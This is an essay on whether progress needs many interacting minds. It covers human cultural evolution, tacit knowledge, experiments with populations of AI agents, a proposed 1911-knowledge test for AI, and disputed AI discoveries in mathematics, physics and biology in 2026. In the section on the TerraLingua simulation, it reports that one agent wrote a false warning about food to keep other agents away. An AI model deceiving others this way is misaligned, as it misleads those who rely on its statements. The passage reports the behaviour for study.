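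Early humans were also less helpless than the contrast with chimpanzees implies. One participant in the forum discussion notes that long before anyone farmed, humans already depended on cooking and grinding food, which they had to learn from each other. Brains and culture probably developed together, and Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues have simulated how this could happen. Large brains need a lot of energy, so they are worth having only if there is enough useful knowledge to fill them, and animals with larger brains can keep and pass on more knowledge. Under the right conditions, growth in either brain size or knowledge leads to growth in the other. The important improvement in individual brains may then have been a better ability to learn from others.

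Why humans developed cumulative technology matters for AI. If better general reasoning made the difference, then a fairly small change in design had enormous effects, and AI developers might find another such change. If social learning made the difference, Vinding argues, nothing comparable can happen again, because the move from no cumulative technology to some happens only once and all later progress expands on it.

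But an expansion can be just as dramatic. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody in 1517 could have recognised the design of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate what a gap in intelligence would be like, but people in 1517 had the same brains as we do, so it is an example of what accumulated knowledge can do. It is also a difficulty for Vinding, since Europeans in 1517 already had writing, mathematics and cumulative technology, and the gap between them and us is still vast.

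Vinding makes a stronger case that people could understand a superhuman machine much better than chimpanzees understand people. People can use physics to work out limits on how much such a machine could compute, and game theory to predict something about how several of them would compete. This understanding is useful, but people could have it and still be outperformed, just as Go players who know the rules perfectly well still lose to computers.

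Social learning may even be AI's greatest advantage. A human expert needs 20 or 30 years of training, and most of that expertise is lost when the expert dies. Developers can copy a trained AI system in minutes, and language models learn from far more text than anyone could read. If a modest improvement in social learning separated humans from chimpanzees, a large one could matter a great deal. Such an improvement would favour a population of AI systems that learn from each other over a single machine that works alone. One participant in the forum discussion thinks that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, concludes that the only remaining difference is speed, and asks how fast AI could accumulate culture.

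### Know-how that nobody has written down

Copying works only for knowledge that some AI system already has. Vinding argues that most of the knowledge people use in the economy is not written down, from how to turn the right handles on an oil rig to how to read a face. Nobody can deduce this tacit knowledge from general principles, so newcomers have to acquire it by trial and error. To expand the economy, an AI system would therefore have to work with the people who have this knowledge. It might do better to cooperate with human society than to damage something it depends on.

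Sotala finds this argument compelling, but less so than it once was. Tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which machines are good at learning from data. Computers had already outperformed people at recognising faces, one of Vinding's own examples. DeepMind's software had improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 percent, even though Google's engineers already had strong reasons to make them efficient. It also showed where information was lacking, so that Google could add sensors. Sotala expects businesses to reorganise themselves in this way until the old know-how becomes unnecessary. Amazon, for instance, lets an algorithm decide where to put things in its warehouses. The arrangement makes little sense to the workers, but it doesn't need to, because the system tells them where to go.

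This answer works best for activities that people repeat many times under similar conditions. A data centre produces a continuous stream of measurements. The laser builders whom Collins interviewed had no such stream, because only a few working devices existed. They also didn't know what to measure, and nobody would have recorded the inductance of a transformer that everybody considered irrelevant. Tacit knowledge is therefore likely to last longest in new fields, where there is little data and people are still finding out what matters.

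A machine could get this knowledge the way people do, by building things and seeing what happens. It would need people or suitable robots to do the work, and each attempt could go no faster than the materials allowed. A reader of Sotala's essay makes the related point that slow manufacturing and transport could stretch a takeoff over decades, depending on how much progress requires physical experiments.

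People pass on tacit knowledge slowly, by working side by side. Once a machine has learned a skill, though, developers can copy its neural network without knowing how to describe what the network has learned. One successful apprenticeship could then serve for every copy, at least where the equipment is the same. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore strong only for the first machine to learn a skill.

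### How far each argument reaches

Naam, Vinding and Chiang make a good case for the historical claim that complex technologies had many makers. Their examples do not establish the social claim, because the companies and civilisations they describe consist of people who can't be copied, enlarged or sped up. Chollet asserts the social claim directly, but mostly infers it from the limits of individual humans. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the strictest version of the claim for tasks with known rules and reliable, easily obtained feedback. For physics and most engineering, the claim remains open. Kasparov's game has little relevance to it, since someone can believe that progress requires many minds without believing that a crowd always beats an expert.

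Evans and colleagues defend the claim that intelligence is social but give up most of the claim that it is human. They expect people to stay involved, but they expect most of the interacting minds to be artificial. The chimpanzee comparison also supports the social claim without the human one, because it suggests that learning from others was decisive for humans but doesn't imply that those others must be human. Holme's objection limits both arguments, since many interacting minds may be necessary for progress but not sufficient.

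The best support for the human claim comes from Farrell and colleagues and from tacit knowledge. But Farrell and colleagues' view of what machines cannot do is out of date, and tacit knowledge, though a real obstacle, shrinks as one when machines gain data and physical skills. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, whose work Sotala discusses, has described how people's part in the process could end even if the social claim is true. AI systems would at first trade with people, because nobody does well alone. But to a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, an hour's work by a person would seem to take about six weeks, so such systems would increasingly prefer to deal with each other. They might keep buying manufactured goods from people as long as people were better at making them.

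## Experiments with populations of AI agents

If AI systems came to deal mainly with each other, as Hall imagines, they would have to keep and improve their own discoveries without human help. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of AI agents can do this. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. Agents are convenient to study because an experimenter can remove one part of the process, such as memory or checking, and run the same population again.

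### Models that check each other's answers

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system designed to imitate the cultural ratchet. It uses four small language models with one to four billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). In each round, the system generates problems close to the limit of what the models can solve. Each model works alone, and its solution survives only if the other three check and accept it. The models also judge which surviving solutions are clearest, and the best ones go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 checked solutions have accumulated, the models retrain on them.

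Zhuang tested the models on four sets of mathematics and science problems and compared POLIS with six methods that train a model without peers. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | Best method without peers | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

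POLIS improved the models by 8.8 to 18.9 points, and beat the best method without peers by 2.9 to 6.5 points. On average, that method achieved about two thirds of POLIS's gain, so most of the improvement did not require a group.

Peer checking mattered most. The four models averaged 54.8 with every part in place and 37.8 without peer checking. That is lower than the 41.5 they started with, so retraining on unchecked solutions made them worse. The average was 45.5 without retraining, 47.8 without the vote on clarity, and 49.6 without the shared memory. Removing any one of these parts left the group below 50.4, the average for the best method in which the models worked alone.

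Three checkers can be much better than one if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and each checker accepts 80 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Three independent checkers would all accept 51 percent of the correct solutions and only 2.7 percent of the wrong ones. If a solution enters the memory only when all three accept it, 95 percent of what enters is correct. If the checkers always make the same mistakes, the figure is 73 percent, the same as with a single checker. Zhuang found that a mixed population improved faster and further than groups of similar models, as this reasoning would predict. Developers who ran many copies of one system would lose much of this benefit.

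Mathematics suits the method because answers are clearly right or wrong. Also, the small models only narrowed the gap with models of 70 billion parameters or more. They got better at problems that other systems could already solve, but did not produce knowledge that no individual system could have reached.

### Notes that outlive their authors

The models in POLIS never die, so nothing forces them to pass on what they know. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world in which agents live for at most 100 steps. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They have to find food, and they can reproduce and leave written notes that others can read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. Another AI model then traced which notes drew on earlier ones.

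| Version of the world | Average steps before the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, minimal guidance) | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Longer memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

Agents instructed to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to eat or reproduce, and soon died out. The standard world produced the longest chains of notes, with an average maximum of 175 links. In one chain, agents recorded their first meetings, then proposed joint projects, and finally wrote a detailed plan for sharing energy.

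With plentiful food, the longest chains averaged only 102 links, mainly because the populations lasted only a quarter as long as those in the standard world. Per step of simulated time, their chains grew more than twice as fast (about 0.24 links against 0.10). The version with plentiful food also gave agents a longer memory. These results don't give much support to the researchers' conclusion that moderate scarcity encourages agents to build on earlier work.

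Long chains also did not necessarily bring improvement. The populations that could not see any notes survived longest, so reading notes evidently did not help agents stay alive, although it was associated with more cooperation and division of labour. One agent wrote a note announcing an "Energy Sharing Hub" that others could activate to transfer energy. The hub could not do anything because notes in this world are only text, but the AI judge gave it four out of five for novelty. Another agent wrote a false warning that food was sparse in the south, in order to keep the others away. *TerraLingua*'s agents kept and elaborated each other's texts, as a ratchet requires, but they had no equivalent of POLIS's step for discarding wrong solutions and no reliable way to keep only the better texts.

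Agents can also learn things from each other that they could not have invented. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a task in which every character they sent took time, and some pairs developed terse codes that an outsider could not read. After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer, who could see up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they saw, though results varied a lot. With one code, the success rate rose from 85 percent for the original pair to 97 percent with the newcomer, and with another it dropped from 94 to 55 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never developed a code of its own, partly learned codes that a stronger model had invented.

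Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Their experiment shows transmission, but it replaced an agent only once, so it could not show a ratchet, which would also require newcomers to improve the code and pass it on to further newcomers.

### Who should share what

In their remedy game with human players, Derex and Boyd varied who could see whose results, and when. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, including Derex, 2026) looks for sharing rules that also take account of what each agent knows. Ten simulated agents play a version of the game Little Alchemy, in which water and fire make steam, which can be combined further. The game has 720 elements, and the agents start with four. After each attempt, a sharing rule decides which past results to send to whom. No agent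 can take in more than 20 results per step.

Each rule is a short computer program. A language model wrote new rules and revised earlier ones, and 150-step simulations measured how many elements a group discovered under each rule. The researchers ran this search five times. Under the five winning rules, groups found on average 33 percent more elements than under the best standard arrangement, and under the best rule they found 37 percent more. The standard arrangements included fixed pairs, pairs with occasional visits, and a random network.

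Colas and colleagues then kept the timing, amount and recipients of sharing the same but chose the content at random. For the 100 top rules, the average fell from 88 elements to 67, about what agents achieved with no sharing at all. So the pattern of connections, which most earlier experiments had studied, did not help by itself in this experiment. The good rules tended to share recent discoveries, especially with agents who already had the ingredients. One rule told agents about failed combinations before they could repeat them. Some kept subgroups apart early in the game and mixed their results later.

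The rules also worked in groups they were not designed for. They gave an advantage of 17 percent with six agents, 49 percent with twenty, and 16 percent when the agents were language models. Larger groups probably gained more because their members have more to sort through, which was also a problem for the people who had to study several paper planes. But using such a rule requires knowing everything that every agent knows. A company running its own AI agents could arrange that, but scientific journals and industries cannot. Nobody has yet tried these rules on people.

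### An archive instead of a society

The search that found these rules was itself a ratchet. It kept every working program in an archive with its score. After a warm-up period, each round of the search chose one earlier program as a parent and showed it to the language model along with two others. The model had to write either an improved version or a fundamentally different program. Simulations scored the result, which joined the archive.

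To choose a parent, the search converts each program's score to a number *f* between 0 (the worst so far) and 1 (the best). It then draws a random number for each program from the distribution

Beta(1 + 3*f*, 4 − 3*f*)

and picks the program with the highest draw. The best program's draws average 0.8 and the worst program's average 0.2, but the worst still beats the best in one comparison out of 70. This gives weak programs an occasional chance, which is useful because a weak program may contain an idea that a later one needs. A search that always started from the current best could get stuck, as the fully connected groups did in the remedy game.

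Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, works on the same principle. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and good versions become starting points for more changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies this to the code of a coding agent. Agents in an archive write modified versions of themselves, and versions that still work join the archive with their scores. The best score on a standard software-repair test rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agents improved their tools and working methods, while the underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

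Such a system could be called a society, because each request to the language model starts without memory of earlier requests, much like the chains of students in Lille who inherited each other's wheel settings. But the successive copies share the same training and do not argue with each other, and an automatic test replaces the critics and rivals that scientists have. If the social claim requires interacting minds, these systems are counterexamples to its strictest version, in the same kind of setting as AlphaGo Zero.

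Comparing POLIS with AlphaEvolve suggests that a population of independent checkers should add more when results are harder to test automatically. POLIS generated new problems with no answer key, so the models had to rely on each other to find mistakes. AlphaEvolve can run a program and measure the result, so it needs fewer independent checks. Someone still has to decide what an automatic test should measure, and in all of these systems people made that decision.

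### Debate inside a single model

A single model may also be able to act as its own critic. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two such models and several ordinary ones, and had another AI model mark passages that resembled conversation. After adjusting for the greater length of its reasoning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose a question and then answer it, and 21.3 points more likely to switch perspective.

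The researchers then tried to change the behaviour directly. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that becomes active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They tested the model on 1,024 puzzles in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it reduced accuracy to 23.8 percent.

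They also trained small models on these puzzles. Questions and disagreements became more common even though the training rewarded only correct answers and the right format. A model that had first studied solutions written as dialogues reached 38 percent accuracy after 40 steps of training, while one that had studied monologues reached 28 percent. A model with no such preparation started more slowly but eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues.

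Evans and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, take these results as evidence that robust reasoning is a social process even within one mind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 444*, goes further and describes language models as "becoming alive", in the sense that they have to represent other perspectives to solve hard problems. Kim and colleagues are more cautious and take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

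A simpler explanation for much of the effect is that the amplified model may just have benefited from doubting its first answer. Amplifying a random conversational feature helped by only about 4 points more than amplifying a random non-conversational feature, so most of the 28-point gain came from something specific to surprise. The amplified model also checked its results far more often. People often express doubt in writing with conversational words such as "wait", so a model that learned from human writing would do the same.

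The AI judge's count of the voices is not conclusive either. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of real debates, where it matched words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. This shows that it can tell different people apart, but not that a text by one author contains several speakers. A mathematician who writes "no, that can't be right" in a notebook would produce a similar pattern.

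A chain of thought does resemble a society, but it lacks something that POLIS found valuable. All its voices come from the same parameters, so none has access to a fact that the others lack, and they probably share most of their blind spots. If anything, the result counts slightly against the social claim, because a model that can usefully argue with itself has less need of other minds. If inner debate counts as social, then so does one person reconsidering an idea, and the claim that progress requires a society becomes almost empty.

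### What the models had already learned

A serious problem with all of these experiments is that every language model in them learned from human culture. Evans and colleagues describe such models as "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". When a population of models improves, it may have found something new or drawn out something its members had already absorbed.

The agents in *TerraLingua* wrote collaboration wikis and manifestos for freedom, both of which are common in online text. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to base their task on an imaginary alien, because models given a human patient to treat fell back on what they knew about medicine. The simple agents in the alchemy game are not language models, but they still use word associations from human text to guess what two elements will make. The language model that wrote the sharing rules may even have been trained on text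 about the advantages of partly connected groups.

Because of this, we can't conclude that AI agents could start a ratchet from nothing. It matters less when asking whether they could continue one, because human inventors also inherit nearly everything they know. To study this, researchers need to know exactly what a model inherited so that they can recognise what it adds.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

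Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with all human cognitive abilities (The News International, *New AGI benchmark*, 2026). He said that AI systems at the time did not generate hypotheses of that quality (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test based on rediscovering known breakthroughs.

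A system with the knowledge of 1911 would have a lot to build on. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no weight. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, which Einstein learned about from a friend, Marcel Grossmann. To pass the test, the system would therefore have to complete the last steps of a collective effort.

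Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models could take those steps. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises his argument. He argues that a system that learns by correcting errors would have had little to learn from, because Newton's theory had almost none. The known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks an AI system would have done the same. He accepts that it could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could come up with them.

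This is a good description of how models learn from data, but Einstein also had a theoretical reason to seek a new theory. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Physicists in 1911 could see that conflict without any new measurement, and so could a system that looked for contradictions between theories. The hard part would be recognising which contradiction was worth years of work.

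That is also a weakness of the test. The computer scientist Panchekha points out that no scientist of the time could have written a prompt that would have led a model to such a discovery. Anyone who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already done part of the work by choosing the question.

Some developers have tried smaller versions. One project, Machina Mirabilis, tested whether models limited to knowledge from around 1900 could discover relativity and quantum physics. Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that they could not. This is little evidence about AI in general, because the models were weak. The version with a cutoff of 1905 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English books and newspapers, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*. Modern models of that size learn from trillions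 of tokens. Much of the important physics was also written in German, not English.

Later knowledge is surprisingly hard to keep out of these models. Their developer had to train a clean version because the standard one's training data included some text from after 1900, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check for such leaks that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, its training data included later text. The developers of Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1930. They avoided modern AI tools for reading the scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

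*Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably remove it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead turn known discoveries into puzzles that leave out the usual terminology. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a familiar idea under a different description.

If a well-trained model produced general relativity from what was known in 1911, it would show that a single system can make a major advance beyond the knowledge it inherited, but not that it could make the many advances that follow without a population. To test more directly whether a population is needed, researchers could give the same historical texts to one model and to a group of different models, with equal computing time, and compare how far each got before progress stopped.

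## AI discoveries and the human work behind them

Researchers know roughly what a model with a cutoff of 1911 or 1930 has inherited. The models that made new discoveries in 2026 had no such cutoff, so their contribution is harder to separate from what people had already done. Mathematics, biology and chemistry each provide a case from that year, and the cases differ most in how people could tell whether the AI system was right.

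### Hundreds of theorems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

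People did little of the work on each result. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August, and finding those solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. People still used the model to prepare those manuscripts, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October, the model wrote most of the text, and OpenAI mentioned human editing for one of the write-ups.

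However, most of the starting material came from human mathematicians, who had developed the definitions and techniques and posed many of the problems. One problem about operator algebras had been open since the 1940s, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But some of the other questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with these itself, rather than anybody at OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of its own goals, which Arthur and Polak's circuit program could not do.

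OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. The error spread because later results reused an earlier one, and improvements accumulate through the same kind of reuse.

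A computer had checked the proofs of about 42 percent of the main results. The rest needed human readers, and few people can judge any one of them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant, and only one had a computer-checked proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

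### What a proof checker replaces

OpenAI checked the proofs with a program called Lean. In Lean, people write definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code. A small core program, the kernel, then tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is certain to establish its theorem, even if nobody has read the proof.

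People can take years to check a proof. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003, and several teams worked through the details. John Morgan and Gang Tian's book-length version appeared in 2007. The Lean proof of 2026 follows that book, so the machine check built on the earlier human one.

AI has also made it much quicker to put known proofs into Lean. Buzzard began a project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with a multi-year grant. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude completed it in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of code, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Lean suits large projects of this kind because a user who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place and carry on, and others can fill the gap later. Contributors don't need to trust each other, because Lean's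 kernel checks every contribution equally strictly, including those from strangers and machines.

Lean can settle whether a proof is valid, so it is a counterexample to the idea that only human institutions can settle which results deserve trust. That idea was one possible ground for the human claim. In the earlier example, three independent checkers still let through 2.7 percent of wrong solutions. Lean's kernel should accept no invalid proofs unless it has a bug.

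But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If a definition is too loose, some trivial object may satisfy it, and Lean will then accept a proof that such objects exist even though the proof settles nothing of interest. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are only a small part of the code.

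The proof that a computer checks can also differ from the published one, so someone who studies the paper may not be reading the checked argument. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the computer-checked Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

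The model found the Navier–Stokes solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But two weeks after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was still very hard to extract any understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting (NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026)). Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but someone has to work out the proof's techniques before others can reuse them.

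In October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve a well-known logic problem. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### A proof that its judges did not fully understand

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate. But nobody had proved that its equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Such a proof is the first half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The second half, still open, is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

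OpenAI's models produced a written proof of the first half on 9 September 2026, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October. These dates come from its announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit. OpenAI asked five outside physicists, led by David Gross, to examine the work. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official statement of the problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten.

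On 10 November the committee of physicists accepted the proof, though its members did not claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages of written argument. Lean's kernel had already established that the conclusion followed from the code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how the physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, so that they could judge whether the conclusion was the right one.

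The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), also found that OpenAI's work did not properly credit the earlier human research it builds on. The proof uses techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. People had also begun to formalise this part of physics in Lean. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, formalised a much simpler theory, in which particles do not interact, to show that Lean could handle long arguments in mathematical physics. Michael Douglas later served on the committee.

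Witten sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme apart from its complexity, and believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, mathematics mainly lacked people who were able and willing to do the work, and the AI system made up for the shortage. This is awkward for the human claim, because the work required rare expertise and the field had not found enough people to do it in forty years. It is less awkward for the historical claim, because the system continued a programme that somebody else had started.

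Woit doubts that the result answers the question. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that Jaffe and Witten's statement excludes proofs of "weak existence (compactness)" unless they also establish properties of the theory. To construct such a theory, mathematicians can replace space and time with a grid and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but it doesn't show whether that limit is the only one or what properties it has. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 0, 1, … stay between 0 and 1, so some sequence chosen from them must approach a limit, but the odd-numbered terms approach 0 and the even-numbered ones approach 1.

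Woit argues that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense. The committee judged that the proof solves the first half of the problem, and Jaffe's membership gives that judgement some weight. Lean can't resolve the disagreement, because both sides can accept that the theorem is true and still disagree about what the problem required.

In physics, even a correct theorem may not describe the world. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026), whose mathematics has been checked in Lean, warns that much else can go wrong in physics. OpenAI also announced a proof about what it called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory in OpenAI's proof has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to explain why particles have mass.

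The committee at first kept the long manuscript private while it examined the claims. Woit reports that within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive written explanations from it. AI may therefore be able to make such proofs readable too, though someone still needs to check that the explanations match the code.

### Credit as a reason to share

Cornish engineers published their engines' performance partly to earn a reputation. Mathematicians have a similar incentive to share their ideas, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement threatened it. Mathematicians had generally expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. More than 8,000 people signed a statement that criticised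 OpenAI for announcing the result before there was time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

OpenAI said that it would not seek academic credit for its later physics and computer science results, and it asked groups of outside experts to explain them and make sure the right people got credit (Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). This is sensible, but it leaves people to work out afterwards which earlier ideas a model used, which is difficult when the model was trained on a vast amount of text and its developer does not publish the training data. Although an AI system doesn't need credit to keep working, people may share less if they get none for the ideas it uses.

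### An enzyme system in viruses

Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced the group's first discovery on 23 September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Agents running on the model Claude Mythos 5 had searched public databases for unusual reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists rely on them for many laboratory techniques.

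In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Other people had collected the raw material from seawater, soil and other habitats. Yoon and colleagues argue that biologists can't keep up with such databases, which double in size every four years. An ordinary search program can handle the volume but finds only features specified in advance, while an expert might notice something unexpected but can look at only a tiny part of the data.

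About 950 AI agents processed about 210 million tokens over 21 hours, according to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. They narrowed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to about 3,500 candidates, then chose 20 for detailed study. Anthropic's scientists had given them a general instruction and five examples of the enzymes.

A supervising AI agent sent a second agent to examine the stretch of DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent loaded the sequence as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and found the same short pattern repeated at regular intervals, although the instruction had not mentioned repeated DNA. It called the stretch "spectacular" in its log, then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, searched the literature and wrote a report for the scientists (SMARTmania's *Claude prošel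 miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*).

Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, but the gaps between the repeats are several times longer. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described the enzyme in a giant virus, along with the non-coding region beside it. The agents' contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene.

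People did all the laboratory work and found that the row of repeats produces a set of separate short RNAs. Published measurements of another group's infected bacteria suggested that these RNAs are abundant, making up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active, and nobody knew what the system does. The agents had found a promising arrangement of genes in less than a day, but explaining it required much slower work.

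Anthropic ran the whole search ten more times. The agents nearly always found the same group of enzymes, but they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the repeats every time. The difficulty was in deciding to look at that DNA, because the most capable models recognised the pattern in at least 90 percent of tests when researchers gave them the sequence.

One success in eleven runs is compatible with quite different success rates. Even if each run had a 20 percent chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in nine. If the chance is one in eleven, 25 runs would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A human expert might need weeks or months for each attempt, so repeating the search 25 times would be impractical, but a company can run many copies of an AI agent at once. It can also tell every future agent to read the neighbouring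 DNA. In that respect the discovery fits Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of invention well, in which a lucky accident becomes useful because a population is large enough to have it and can then pass the lesson on.

### Who found the repeats first?

A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a report first published by The New York Times, describes the dispute. Mestre had come across the enzymes in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a biotechnology company's 2023 patent filing that covered some of them. His team had found the associated RNA genes more than a year before the announcement but had not yet published.

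But they had used Claude throughout. Mestre had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the systems, and his team had shared its analysis of the same infection data that Anthropic's agents later used. He worried that the company had trained newer models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

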